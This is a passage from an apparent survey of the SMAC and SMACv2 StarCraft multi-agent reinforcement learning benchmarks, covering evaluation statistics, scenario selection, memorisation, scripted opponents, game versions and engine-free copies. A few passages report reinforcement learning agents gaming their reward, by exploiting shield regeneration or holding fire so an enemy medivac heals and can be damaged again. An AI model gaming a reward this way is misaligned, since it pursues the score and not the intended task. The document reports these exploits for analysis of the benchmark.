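1. In each scenario, draw runs at random from the ones available, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before.
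2. Compute the overall score from these runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the scores.

For the overall score, they favour the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This prevents a few extreme results from dominating, but when most scenarios are nearly solved, it can also discard the ones that still separate the methods. Applied to the 14 medians from Yu and colleagues' study, it cuts IPPO's lead over QMIX from 11 points to 5 because it drops the scenarios in which QMIX did worst.

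### Picking the battles

SMAC has 23 scenarios and no rule about which ones a paper must use, so researchers can run many and report only the few that suit their method. Gorsane and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by reanalyzing the original 2019 data, which has five runs per method in each of 14 scenarios. On the full set, QMIX outperformed VDN, as Samvelyan and colleagues had reported. Gorsane and colleagues then selected six scenarios, two from each level of difficulty: corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m, bane_vs_bane, 3s_vs_5z and 2s_vs_1sc. On these six, the two methods performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

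The published medians show the same pattern. QMIX leads VDN by 12 points over all 14 scenarios, but trails by 58 per cent to 59 over those six. Over MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg alone, QMIX would lead by 59 per cent to 7. There are 3,003 ways to choose six scenarios from 14, and the selection above looks reasonable. Agreeing on a fixed list before anyone runs an experiment would remove the temptation to choose scenarios that favour one method.

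By 2021, the choice of scenarios had also begun to affect whether a new method could show any improvement. Gorsane and colleagues collected the best published win rate for 14 popular scenarios and found most of them at or near 100 per cent, with a few at 80 to 90. They asked whether the field had overfitted to SMAC, meaning that its methods had become good at these particular battles without becoming better at cooperation in general. High scores alone can't answer that, because methods that had become better at cooperation in general could produce the same scores.

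### Solved battles in 2026

Researchers still use the original SMAC, and they can keep it difficult by leaving out the easy scenarios. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduces the S2Q method, uses only 5m_vs_6m and five "super hard" scenarios. The paper reports an average win rate of 73 per cent for S2Q and 44 per cent for QMIX over five runs.

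S2Q's 29-point lead over an untuned baseline is hard to interpret, because Hu and colleagues' general settings had given QMIX an average of 92 per cent in the same six scenarios five years earlier. Even VDN had averaged 86 per cent. The training budgets and other details may differ, so these numbers don't show that S2Q is worse than QMIX.

Short training can also understate how well a method performs, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that this can change a ranking. When MAPPO trained for the same number of steps as RODE, a method that groups actions into roles, it won 52 per cent of battles in MMM2 and RODE won 90 per cent. With its full number of training steps, MAPPO won 91 per cent.

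Li and colleagues trained for one to five million steps, depending on the scenario. Their method, QSIM, addresses a known flaw of Q-learning, which always uses the highest estimated value and so tends to pick estimates that are too high by accident. QSIM averages over similar actions instead. Adding it to QMIX raised the median win rate from 38 to 76 per cent in MMM2 and from 15 to 57 per cent in 3s5z_vs_3s6z. In 2s3z, where QMIX already won 98 per cent of games, it added only one point. RIIT, which Hu and colleagues built in 2021 mainly to study QMIX's constraint, had the best score in 3s5z_vs_3s6z, at 66 per cent.

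Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *MA-JEPA*, gave agents far less training, with 100,000 steps in most scenarios and 400,000 at most. MA-JEPA learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and the agents train on its predictions as well as in the game. Its closest rival, DMAWM, also uses a world model. The table shows mean win rates in per cent over up to three runs. The last column shows Yu and colleagues' MAPPO scores, which came from much longer training.

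| Scenario | Steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | MAPPO | MAPPO, up to 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100,000 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 100,000 | 74 | 96 | 0 | 100 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 200,000 | 78 | 75 | 0 | 100 |
| corridor | 400,000 | 66 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

A battle that MAPPO eventually wins every time can therefore still show which methods learn faster. In the last three scenarios, the differences between MAPPO and the two world models are too large for chance in the test battles to explain. The difference between the two world models in corridor is much less certain, because DMAWM's runs there had a standard deviation of 45 points.

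Kaplowitz and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of game steps, which leaves out the computation a world model needs to generate imagined battles. On a simulator that can produce millions of steps overnight, MAPPO might still train a winning team sooner. The step count matters more where each real trial is slow or expensive, as with robots.

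## What a high win rate failed to show: SMACv2 and later tests

By 2021, well-tuned teams won nearly every battle in most SMAC scenarios. But a high win rate doesn't show whether a team is reacting to the enemy or has memorised a sequence of orders. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Moalla and colleagues, 2022) tested for memorisation by training agents that could see almost nothing.

### Winning by timetable

"SMACv2: An Improved Benchmark for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" compared two versions each of MAPPO and QMIX. In the closed-loop version, agents received SMAC's usual observations and the current time step. In the open-loop version, they received only the time step and their own identity number. An open-loop agent can learn to move east at step 12, for example, but cannot adjust when an enemy appears somewhere unexpected.

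If nothing varies between battles, a team can win by giving the same orders at the same times, whether or not it looks at the battle. SMAC comes close to this because both armies always start in the same places, the enemy follows a script, and chance affects only details such as the exact delay between shots.

For example, the ideal plan for five marines against five fits in a small table, where A to E stand for the enemy marines.

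| Volley | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine 1 | A | A | B | B | C | D | D | E |
| Marine 2 | A | A | B | C | C | D | D | E |
| Marine 3 | A | A | B | C | C | D | E | E |
| Marine 4 | A | B | B | C | C | D | E | E |
| Marine 5 | A | B | B | C | D | D | E | E |

Each target depends only on the marine's number and the volley, so marines with timetables can divide their fire correctly without observing anything.

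Ellis and colleagues trained each version three times per scenario and plotted the average win rates. They trained open-loop QMIX only in scenarios that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved. The table groups the main scenarios by result.

| Result without observations | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| MAPPO does as well as with observations | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| MAPPO wins often, but clearly less than with observations | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
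| QMIX does well | 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 |
| Neither method learns a good policy | 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z, corridor |

A high win rate in the first group is therefore no evidence that agents can respond to what they see. The failures in the last group are harder to interpret. In 2c_vs_64zg, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing while open-loop QMIX did well, so a fixed sequence of actions can win even if one algorithm fails to find it. 5m_vs_6m may be a real exception, since a slight delay in a single shot can make a small, outnumbered team lose.

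However, the open-loop agents also received SMAC's list of available actions, which shows which enemies are within range. An agent that always attacks the lowest-numbered enemy on the list will switch targets when that enemy dies, which is a crude form of focus fire. Without this list, the agents might have won less often.

### Which observations matter?

Ellis and colleagues also tested how much QMIX's value estimates depend on each kind of information. They recorded battles played by QMIX teams that won almost every time. They then trained a second network to reproduce QMIX's estimates of the team's value with some of the inputs set to zero. The second network's error rises if a hidden input matters and the network cannot infer it from the others.

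Hiding everything had surprisingly little effect. The typical error stayed below 12 per cent of the average value in every SMAC scenario except 5m_vs_6m, where it was 21 per cent. The stage of a battle apparently predicts well how many points a strong team will still earn.

An agent may still need observations to choose its actions well, even when the team's future reward can be predicted accurately without them. Suppose the team expects about 10 more points and shooting the right enemy adds 0.3. A prediction that is off by 5 per cent, or 0.5 points, looks accurate but can still favour the wrong target. In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the prediction error with everything hidden was only 9 per cent, yet no open-loop team learned to win.

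Hiding smaller groups of inputs showed that health mattered in several of the harder Terran battles, including 5m_vs_6m, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2, and that the distance to enemies mattered early in 5m_vs_6m. In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the network could do without the allies' last actions, or without everything else about the allies, but not without both. The two kinds of information overlap, since much about a unit's last action can be inferred from its situation. In most scenarios, hiding any single feature made little difference.

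### New armies and new starting positions

SMACv2 makes timetables useless by changing the battle every time. Each scenario uses one race and draws every unit at random from three types:

| Race | 45 per cent each | 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | marine, marauder | medivac |
| Protoss | stalker, zealot | colossus |
| Zerg | zergling, hydralisk | baneling |

The types in the last column are rare because a battle with too many colossi depends almost entirely on who uses them better, and with too many banelings, the agents learn to hide in corners and wait for the enemy's banelings to blow themselves up. Armies of equal size contain the same types, and any extra enemy units come from the same random draw. A Terran team of five marines, the standard army of the earlier tests, comes up in about 2 per cent of battles (0.45⁵).

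The starting positions vary too. In "reflect" battles, the allied units start at random points on one side of the map and the enemies at the mirror-image points on the other. In "surround" battles, the allies start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. Each agent now observes its own position on the map, which SMAC left out of its observations.

The third change gives each type of unit its true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II, instead of SMAC's fixed sight range of 9 and attack range of 6. Ellis and colleagues kept a minimum attack range of 2, because the true range of melee units made attacking too difficult. They also fixed a flaw in the reward function that could reward a team when enemies healed. SMAC's agents had exploited a similar flaw by letting enemy shields regenerate.

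There are 15 scenarios, five for each race: 5 units against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11, and 20 against 23. The open-loop policy failed in all of them, even though it still received the list of available actions. Value estimates also became harder to predict without observations. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average value.

| Scenario | Nothing hidden | Everything hidden |
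|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z (SMAC) | 4 | 9 |
| 5m_vs_6m (SMAC) | 14 | 21 |
| Protoss, 5 v 5 (SMACv2) | 6 | 18 |
| Terran, 5 v 5 (SMACv2) | 9 | 24 |
| Zerg, 5 v 5 (SMACv2) | 16 | 33 |

When agents received observations, QMIX generally did better than MAPPO over 10 million training steps, most clearly in two of the large Protoss battles. Ellis and colleagues describe win rates as roughly even between equal armies and very low against larger ones, especially with 20 units against 23. Zerg battles were the hardest. MAPPO was still improving in several scenarios when training ended, so a longer run might have changed the ranking.

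The SMACv2 paper tested which change made the battles harder by removing the changes one at a time from the five-unit scenarios. Without random starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100 per cent of battles. Using a single unit type also made the battles much easier, while the new ranges had only a small effect. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from having to fight well in many different situations, and much less from the limited sight range.

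SMACv2 draws its training and test battles from the same distribution, so a team has to handle new combinations, but never a new unit type or a new kind of starting position.

Researchers still use SMACv2 in 2026. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare a new method with QMIX, VDN and others. The method summarises each agent's history as a few "concepts" and weights these using a context computed from the whole team's concepts. According to the paper, the agents also use this shared context after training. A win rate for such a team is not directly comparable with one for QMIX, whose agents act without any information from one another.

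### Enemies that only one agent can see

Random battles don't force agents to rely on what only a teammate knows. Ellis and colleagues observed that agents in SMACv2 learn to group together and then all see much the same thing. They therefore designed a harder setting called extended partial observability.

The first agent to spot an enemy sees it normally. The program makes one random draw for each other agent. With probability p, that agent can also see the enemy whenever it is in sight range. Otherwise, the enemy stays invisible to that agent, even up close. If the agent that first spotted the enemy dies, the next one to come within range always sees it, and the program draws again for the rest. In a team of five, an average of three agents can see each enemy if p is 0.5, and only one can if p is 0.

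The agents cannot send each other messages, so an agent that cannot see an enemy has to infer the enemy's presence from how its teammates behave. But the list of available actions reveals an enemy once it comes within range, so the researchers also ran five-against-five battles without the list.

### An enemy with a single order

SMACv2 leaves the enemy's tactics unchanged. Ellis and colleagues noticed that enemy units chase the allied team aggressively, so agents can lure them out of position.

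The enemy is simpler than SMAC's "very difficult" setting suggests. Michalski and colleagues ran MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor at different difficulty levels, using the same random seed and randomly acting agents. The enemy behaved identically at every level, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. After also removing the AI player from the game, they concluded that it never gives the enemy units orders. The units follow a single order in the map file, to attack-move towards a point near where the allied team usually starts.

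A team can therefore win by learning to beat this one pattern of behaviour. The 2012 Brood War search program did much the same once it knew its opponent's script.

SMAC-Hard, which Deng and colleagues released in 2024, varies the opponent. According to *MARPO* (2025), which tests a learning method on it, SMAC-Hard adds a mixture of enemy scripts, random switching between strategies, and an interface through which learned teams can play each other. The interface allows transfer tests, in which a team trains against one opponent and then fights another. A large drop in win rate would suggest that the team had learned the weaknesses of a particular script rather than generally useful tactics.

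The name is easy to confuse with "SMAC-Hard+", which *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses for a set of difficult maps without mixed opponents. When that paper uses the mixed opponents, it adds "_Hard" to the map's name. 5m_vs_6m_Hard has the same armies, observations, actions and reward as 5m_vs_6m, so comparing a method's scores on the two would isolate the effect of the opponent.

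*SLICR* (2026) replaces the scripted enemies with learned ones. Its experiments train enemy teams with VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, then freeze them and use them as a set of opponents. The published curves show how many enemies a team eliminates, but not how often it wins.

A single scripted opponent has the advantage of giving every researcher the same problem. A published mixture of scripts or frozen teams keeps that advantage if everyone uses the same mixture. But scripts and frozen teams do not learn from the team they are fighting, so a high score against them does not show that the team could handle an enemy that adapts.

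### Do the agents need memory?

SMAC's designers listed partial observability among its main challenges. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents in popular benchmarks need to deal with it. They trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios, with ten runs each, and compared recurrent networks with feed-forward networks, which have no memory.

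Memory reliably improved performance in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, and the researchers conclude that success rarely requires the kind of reasoning that Dec-POMDPs are meant to capture. Combat battles were an exception, with memory helping in all 12 they tested. These battles came from SMAX, which reimplements SMAC-style battles without the StarCraft II engine.

They also measured whether the agents' behaviour was linked. The table gives the number of SMAX scenarios in which each test was positive.

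| Test | SMAC-style maps (9) | SMACv2-style maps (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory improves performance | 9 | 3 |
| A teammate's information helps predict an agent's action | 6 | 2 |
| Agents' actions are linked at the same moment | 4 | 0 |
| A teammate's past helps predict an agent's action | 6 | 2 |

The test of teammates' information uses the quantity

I(hᵢ ; aⱼ | hⱼ)

which measures how much agent i's history hᵢ reveals about agent j's action aⱼ to someone who already knows agent j's own history hⱼ. For agents that act separately, the exact answer is always zero. Agent j chooses from its own history and its own random draws, so agent i's history has nothing to add. The positive results must therefore come from approximating the histories or from estimating the quantity with limited data. They are poor evidence that agents have to work out what their teammates know.

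The test of simultaneous actions is also easy to misread, because it ignores any link between the agents' actions that their current observations explain. If two marines see the same weakened enemy and shoot it, the test counts no link between their actions. The agents could therefore have had excellent focus fire on the SMACv2-style maps despite the result of zero.

The comparison of networks with and without memory is more convincing, but it doesn't show what the agents remember. A kiting stalker may use memory only to track when it last fired. An agent can also use memory as a clock, which is all it needs to follow a timetable. Neither use involves inferring what a teammate knows. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) calls for new environments in which agents have to use memory to reason about one another.

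If limited sight were the main obstacle, changing the sight range should greatly affect the win rate. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, trained QMIX with three sight ranges. The table gives QMIX's average win rate in per cent over three runs.

| Scenario | Sight range 5 | Sight range 9 (standard) | Sight range 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
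| 3s_vs_5z | 84 | 70 | 66 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 31 | 6 | 22 |

The runs in the first and last rows varied too much to support a conclusion, with standard deviations of up to 54 points. In 8m_vs_9m, where the runs varied far less, cutting the sight range from 9 to 5 made no noticeable difference. Part of the reason may be that the agents still received the list of available actions. With SMAC's usual shooting range of 6, this list reveals some enemies just out of sight.

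### Teammates that trained together

SMAC tests each team with the same members it had in training. In most methods, the teammates are also copies of a single network. A convention such as "the lowest-numbered marine goes left" works if every member has learned it, but the win rate does not show what would happen if one member had learned to go right.

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when cooperation breaks down. During training, a program repeatedly divides the team into two groups. It hides the parts of one group's observations that depend most on what the other group does, and changes some of the agents' actions to disrupt coordination. In one example, which separates a single agent from its seven teammates, the 35 numbers the program selects to hide are those that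 describe the teammates.

Teams trained under these attacks coped better with a range of disruptions, including the complete absence of some teammates, than teams trained with earlier robust methods. Testing a team with missing teammates comes close to testing it with unfamiliar partners, but an unfamiliar partner may follow a different convention and get in the way.

The omission hardly matters for some applications. A company that operates all the robots in a warehouse, for example, can train them together. The omission matters more when the agents come from different developers or have to work with people.

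### Scripts written by a language model

Zhang and colleagues also tried to win SMAC battles without training a neural network on them. They gave SMAC's source code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran on the language model GPT-6 Astra. Codex wrote a control program, then tested and revised it using at most 1,600 battles. The finished program runs without the language model and chooses each unit's action separately, based on that unit's own observations, available actions and previous action.

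The table gives average win rates in per cent over three runs. In the middle column, Codex could read a description of the task but not the source code.

| Scenario | QMIX, about 2 million steps | Script, no source code | Script, with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 95 | 79 | 85 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 6 | 93 | 100 |
| corridor | 0 | 94 | 99 |

QMIX's low scores are partly due to its short training, since better-tuned versions had won more than 90 per cent of battles in 3s5z_vs_3s6z and corridor by 2021. The scripts' scores are slightly inflated because each is a run's best result in a 100-battle test during development. Even so, simple scripts matched or beat the best learned teams in two scenarios that SMAC's designers classed as "super hard".

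The rules for 3s5z_vs_3s6z are simple. A stalker retreats if an enemy zealot comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the stalker has fired in the last few steps. Otherwise it shoots. Each zealot ranks the enemy stalkers it can see by distance, health and shields, then attacks the best target or walks towards it. Because all five zealots use the same formula and see much the same enemies, they tend to choose the same target without communicating.

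Some of the code relies on the battle being the same every time. The program identifies the map by its observation length of 136 numbers, then adds a small fixed sideways push to the stalkers' retreat during the first 25 steps. Because this push follows a fixed schedule, it might hurt performance in SMACv2, where the armies can start anywhere.

The scripts also kept more of their units alive, which a win rate doesn't measure. In 8m_vs_9m, QMIX won more often than the scripts but lost 86 per cent of its marines, while the scripts lost 54 per cent. SMAC's default reward gave QMIX little incentive to protect them.

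These results show that the winning behaviour in 3s_vs_5z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and corridor is simple to script but hard to discover by trial and error. The scenarios had seemed to need sophisticated play because the hand-written baseline of 2019, a weaker script, won no battles in them.

A script does not replace the benchmark for people who study learning, because Codex started with prior knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included material on kiting and on SMAC itself, which would help explain why the model did so well without the source code. Its scripts first reached an 80 per cent win rate after roughly 19,000 to 71,000 game steps, but that count excludes the language model's computation.

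Language models had been much less reliable when they controlled the units directly. *LLM-PySC2* (2024) reports that they sometimes won complex battles, including those in SMAC, but could not make correct decisions consistently.

### One policy for one army

Most learned SMAC policies work only with a particular number of units. An agent receives 55 numbers in 5m_vs_6m and 105 in 10m_vs_11m, so a network built for one battle cannot take observations from the other as input. A win rate in 5m_vs_6m therefore does not show whether the team has learned to use marines in general.

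The scripts had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues asked the coding agent to adapt its 8m_vs_9m program to three other marine battles, with one revision and no test battles. The adapted programs won 94 per cent of battles with ten marines against eleven, 14 per cent with five against six, and none with 27 against 30. Their rules evidently suited a particular size of battle.

*DLM* (Zhang, Cheng and He, 2026) avoids fixed formats by turning observations and actions into sentences. It fine-tunes a language model with about a billion parameters on recorded battles from several maps. More enemies only make the text longer, so the same model can play with armies of different sizes, including on maps it did not train on. Each agent still acts on its own history. If the model chooses an action the game does not allow, the program draws another.

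Specialising in one army is reasonable for finding which method learns a given task fastest, but it limits the score's value as evidence of general skill at combat or cooperation.

### What the battles measure

The original battles mostly leave out five abilities. The table lists them with the closest available test.

| Ability | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Responding to unfamiliar situations | SMACv2 |
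| Inferring what only a teammate can see | SMACv2 with extended partial observability |
| Fighting different opponents | SMAC-Hard, or frozen learned teams |
| Working with unfamiliar teammates | Battles with missing or disrupted teammates |
| Coping with a different team size | One policy across several maps |

The battles are still useful for comparing learning methods because they test credit assignment, which becomes very hard when the reward shows only whether the team won. With such a reward, QMIX won no battles in any of the four scenarios that Zhang and colleagues tried, while scripts written under the same condition won all or nearly all battles in three of them and 56 per cent in the fourth, 8m_vs_9m. Exploration was also part of QMIX's problem, and these results don't separate its effect from that of credit assignment.

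The battles also test target selection. Hiding the enemies' health affected the value estimates more than hiding any other individual feature that Ellis and colleagues tested in SMACv2. In the corridor scenario, a team has to find and hold a good position before the enemy arrives. SMACv2 makes positioning harder because the right place to stand changes with every battle.

Methods that all reach win rates near 100 per cent can still differ in how fast they learn. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, QMIX needed about 1.6 million steps to win 80 per cent of battles in 3s_vs_5z and 0.5 million in 8m_vs_9m.

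Early in training, however, a win rate can hide progress. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) describe a SMAC team that had a win rate of 0 per cent even though it gained a clear advantage in numbers before losing to the last surviving enemy. Their system uses a language model to analyse recordings of battles and choose what the team practises next. It kept the team on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80 per cent.

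## Game versions and engine-free copies, 2019 to 2026

Every SMAC score also depends on the installed version of StarCraft II. WhiRL, the Oxford laboratory behind SMAC, warns on the suite's code page that performance is not always comparable between versions, although Rashid and colleagues had moved to the game in 2018 partly because they expected a more stable testing environment. The SMAC paper's results come from version 4.6.2, build 69232, and WhiRL stresses that they do not come from version 4.10, the newest on Blizzard's list of Linux builds.

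### Versions 4.6.2 and 4.10

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) say on the code page for *Weighted QMIX* that the underlying dynamics of the two game versions differ so much that nobody can compare runs across them.

Neither group states the size of the difference, but two sets of QMIX results give a rough idea. Samvelyan and colleagues used version 4.6.2 of the game in 2019, and Hu and colleagues used 4.10 in 2021. Hu and colleagues' untuned QMIX won 98 per cent of battles in MMM2 and 100 per cent in 2c_vs_64zg, compared with 69 and 58 per cent in 2019. In corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, QMIX won 3 per cent or less in both studies. The newer version may well be easier in some scenarios, and *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) calls 4.6.2 the "difficult version". But the two groups also trained QMIX with different settings, so it is unclear how much of those gaps comes from the game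 version.

A new version of StarCraft II might also explain why IQL's win rates changed sharply between SMAC's first release and the final paper, even though IQL had no new network layers. WhiRL describes the run data it published with the paper as outdated because of changes in the game.

None of these groups says which change was responsible. A patch could alter a unit's weapon, speed or targeting. SMAC might be unusually sensitive to patches because its designers made the allied units by copying the standard ones in the map editor, but used the standard units themselves as enemies. If the copies keep their old stats when Blizzard adjusts the standard units, the patch changes only the enemy army.

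Differences in scores between versions would matter less if the methods still ranked in the same order. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* predicts no significant change in ranking under 4.10. *RiskQ* (2023) uses 4.6 for its main experiments but repeats the MMM2 comparison in 4.10, where its method still performs strongly against a tuned QMIX and two other methods. This is weak evidence because it covers only one scenario. Using the same version does not guarantee matching scores either, as Gorsane and colleagues had found different QMIX scores in MMM2 even among papers with the same version and training length.

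### Blizzard's interface after 2019

Blizzard's list of Linux builds ends at version 4.10, and its C++ library for the interface had no recorded changes for more than five years after 2019. Blizzard apparently left the research tools available but mostly stopped developing them.

Some old inconveniences remain. WhiRL says the easiest way to save and watch a StarCraft II replay on Linux is to use Wine, which Brood War researchers also relied on.

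Researchers were still running the battles in the StarCraft II engine in February 2026. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from that month, used a server with Ubuntu 20.04, a version of Linux from 2020, so its experiments don't show that the old builds work on current systems. Li and colleagues also used the engine that month, for both SMAC and SMACv2. *AIR*, from December 2024, still used version 4.6.2 of the game for both suites, six years after Blizzard's monthly patches had superseded it.

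Scores are easier to compare when the game no longer changes. Brood War researchers had a fixed game in version 1.16.1, and Linux users of StarCraft II now have something similar by default. But two frozen Linux versions are in common use, and Windows or Mac users who follow SMAC's instructions get Blizzard's latest release. Reporting the build number would solve most of this problem. Because the code is closed, however, only Blizzard can fix faults in a frozen version or adapt it to new operating systems.

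### SMAClite, a copy in Python

SMAClite, a rebuild of SMAC that runs without the game, began as Michalski's master's project at the University of Edinburgh. Michalski (2022), in *Starcraft II "Lite" Environment For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Research*, complains that SMAC assumes familiarity with the game, when an AI researcher who doesn't play it may not know how a zergling differs from a marine. SMAClite describes each of these units in a short text file, so researchers can compare them directly.

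A unit's file lists its hit points, damage, cooldown, speed, range and size. A scenario's file gives the number of units on each side, their starting positions and the terrain, which is drawn as rows of characters (an underscore for open ground, an X for a wall). In an example modelled on 10m_vs_11m, the allies start at point (9, 16) and the enemies at (23, 16). The file also sets the enemies' destination to (9, 16), so they march straight at the allies' starting point.

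Each agent decision covers eight game steps of a sixteenth of a second. In every game step, the program does the following:

1. Units drop targets that have died or that their orders no longer allow.
2. Each unit picks the velocity it would like, usually a straight line towards its target or destination.
3. A collision-avoidance algorithm called ORCA adjusts those velocities.
4. In random order, the units move, recover and attack.

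ORCA treats units as circles. If two units would collide within the next second, it finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that prevents this, and each unit makes half of the change. Michalski and colleagues altered this rule so that when one of the units is standing still, the moving one makes the whole change. Under the original rule, a zergling could push through a line of stationary zealots, and blocking a passage would be useless.

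SMAClite leaves out the delay between the start of an attack and its damage. In StarCraft II, a spine crawler's attack animation takes 0.238 seconds, about four game steps, so a stalker can get away before it is hit. In 2s_vs_1sc, where several methods quickly reach the full 20 points in SMAC, the best learner averaged only about 15 in SMAClite. Michalski and colleagues attribute the lower score to the missing delay, which would also make kiting harder. If they are right, a patch that changed one animation by a fraction of a second could shift SMAC scores just as much.

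SMAClite also differs in its reward function, which rewards all damage, including damage to units that a medivac has healed. Agents in MMM2 learned to exploit this by killing the enemy medivac last and sometimes holding their fire so that it could heal its teammates. Their average return was 24.6, above the intended maximum of 20. Michalski and colleagues knew about the exploit and kept it as an interesting interaction.

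### Moving trained teams into the real game

Michalski and colleagues checked SMAClite against SMAC by taking teams trained in SMAClite and placing them in SMAC without further training. The table gives the teams' average returns. MAA2C and IA2C are both actor-critic methods, but only MAA2C has a central critic. The last column gives an upper bound on the win rate. A win earns about 20 points or more, so a team that averages 5 points can't have won more than a quarter of its battles.

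| Scenario | Method | SMAClite, trained | SMAC, start of training | SMAC, trained | Highest possible SMAC win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | QMIX | 16.2 | 0 | 11.4 | 57 |
| 3s5z | VDN | 20 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 45 |
| MMM2 | MAPPO | 24.6 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 34 |
| corridor | MAA2C | 20.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 22 |
| 3s_vs_5z | IQL | 18.1 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 47 |
| bane_vs_bane | IA2C | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 99 |

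Training in the copy helped in every scenario, so some of the skill carried over to SMAC. But in each of the first five, the team scored clearly lower in SMAC than in the copy, and some teams may not have won a single battle there. In the last, the team scored 19 before it had learned much. These figures show that the two environments pose related challenges, rather than the equivalent ones Michalski and colleagues describe.

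In the corridor scenario, SMAClite's zerglings are much worse than StarCraft II's at surrounding a line of zealots. They have no pathfinding and tend to stop in front of obstacles, so a line that holds in SMAClite can collapse in StarCraft II.

The ranking of the methods carried over between SMAC and its engine-free copy better than the trained teams did. Michalski and colleagues trained nine methods in the copy with the settings that Papoudakis and colleagues had used in SMAC, and the final rankings were largely the same. In MMM2, for instance, MAPPO, VDN and QMIX ranked highest in both.

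SMAClite needs about 100 megabytes of memory, compared with 600 for SMAC. The plain Python version is slower than StarCraft II in every scenario tested, and more than six times slower in corridor. With an optional C++ module for collisions, SMAClite takes 17 to 51 per cent less time per step than SMAC. For four million steps of MMM2, that would cut the simulation time from about 19 hours to 11.

### Ten thousand battles at once

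A much larger speed-up requires running the battles on a graphics processor. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) did this in *JaxMARL* with SMAX, a simplified version of SMAC written in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing. Several of these researchers had worked on SMAC or SMACv2.

A graphics processor is fast when it applies the same arithmetic to many numbers, so SMAX stores a battle as arrays of fixed size. In 5m_vs_6m, the positions of the 11 units take up 22 numbers. For 10,000 battles, JAX stacks these into one array of 220,000 numbers, and a single instruction moves every unit in every battle. Because the arrays can't shrink, dead units stay in them and submit dummy actions. The agents' neural networks run on the same chip, which saves the time normally spent copying data between the simulator and the learner.

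The table gives the number of steps per second with randomly acting agents.

| Battle | SMAC, one copy | SMAX, one battle | SMAX, 100 battles | SMAX, 10,000 battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 83 | 540 | 45,000 | 2,700,000 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 150 | 11,000 | 190,000 |

In 2s3z, the right-hand figure is about 32,000 times the left-hand one. This overstates SMAX's advantage, because researchers can run several copies of StarCraft II side by side and real agents need time to compute their actions and learn. When Rutherford and colleagues measured a complete training run with independent PPO, SMAX was up to 31 times as fast as SMAC. They also report that it was 40,000 times as fast when one processor trained many separate teams at the same time.

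The larger figure matters for statistics because most papers on cooperative learning rely on few training runs, and a graphics processor makes both extra runs and testing faster. The standard error of a 70 per cent win rate is about eight percentage points over 32 test battles and less than half a point over 10,000. If each battle lasted 100 steps, 10,000 battles would take under half a second at the top speed in the table, not counting the agents' own computation. Luck in the test battles would then hardly affect the measured win rate, though differences between training runs would remain.

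Fast simulation helps PPO more than Q-learning. In SMAX, a PPO run took 10 minutes on average, and a Q-learning run took 60. Q-learning's replay memory takes up space on the graphics processor, and the method works badly if new battles arrive much faster than it can learn from them. Rutherford and colleagues left the largest maps out of their main comparison for lack of memory. PPO therefore has an advantage before win rates are compared, much as it did with Papoudakis and colleagues' larger step budget.

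### Different rules and a better enemy

SMAX's speed comes partly from simpler rules. It has no medivacs, colossi or banelings, and it simply pushes apart units that overlap after moving. The 2023 release includes eight of the 14 scenarios in the final SMAC paper. It omits MMM2 and 2c_vs_64zg, which produced much of QMIX's lead over VDN in 2019, and it also omits corridor.

Protoss units have extra health instead of shields. Rutherford and colleagues consider this a minor change because shields recover only after ten seconds out of combat, which rarely happens. However, early agents in SMAC exploited shield recovery to earn the same reward twice, and the change also prevents this.

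Some attacks in SMAX take effect at the same moment, so two marines can kill each other and a battle can end in a draw, which earns neither team anything.

Agents in SMAX also receive the weapon cooldowns of the units they can see, which SMAC's standard observations leave out. A kiting stalker therefore has less need to remember when it last fired. Memory still helped in all 12 SMAX battles that Tessera and colleagues tested.

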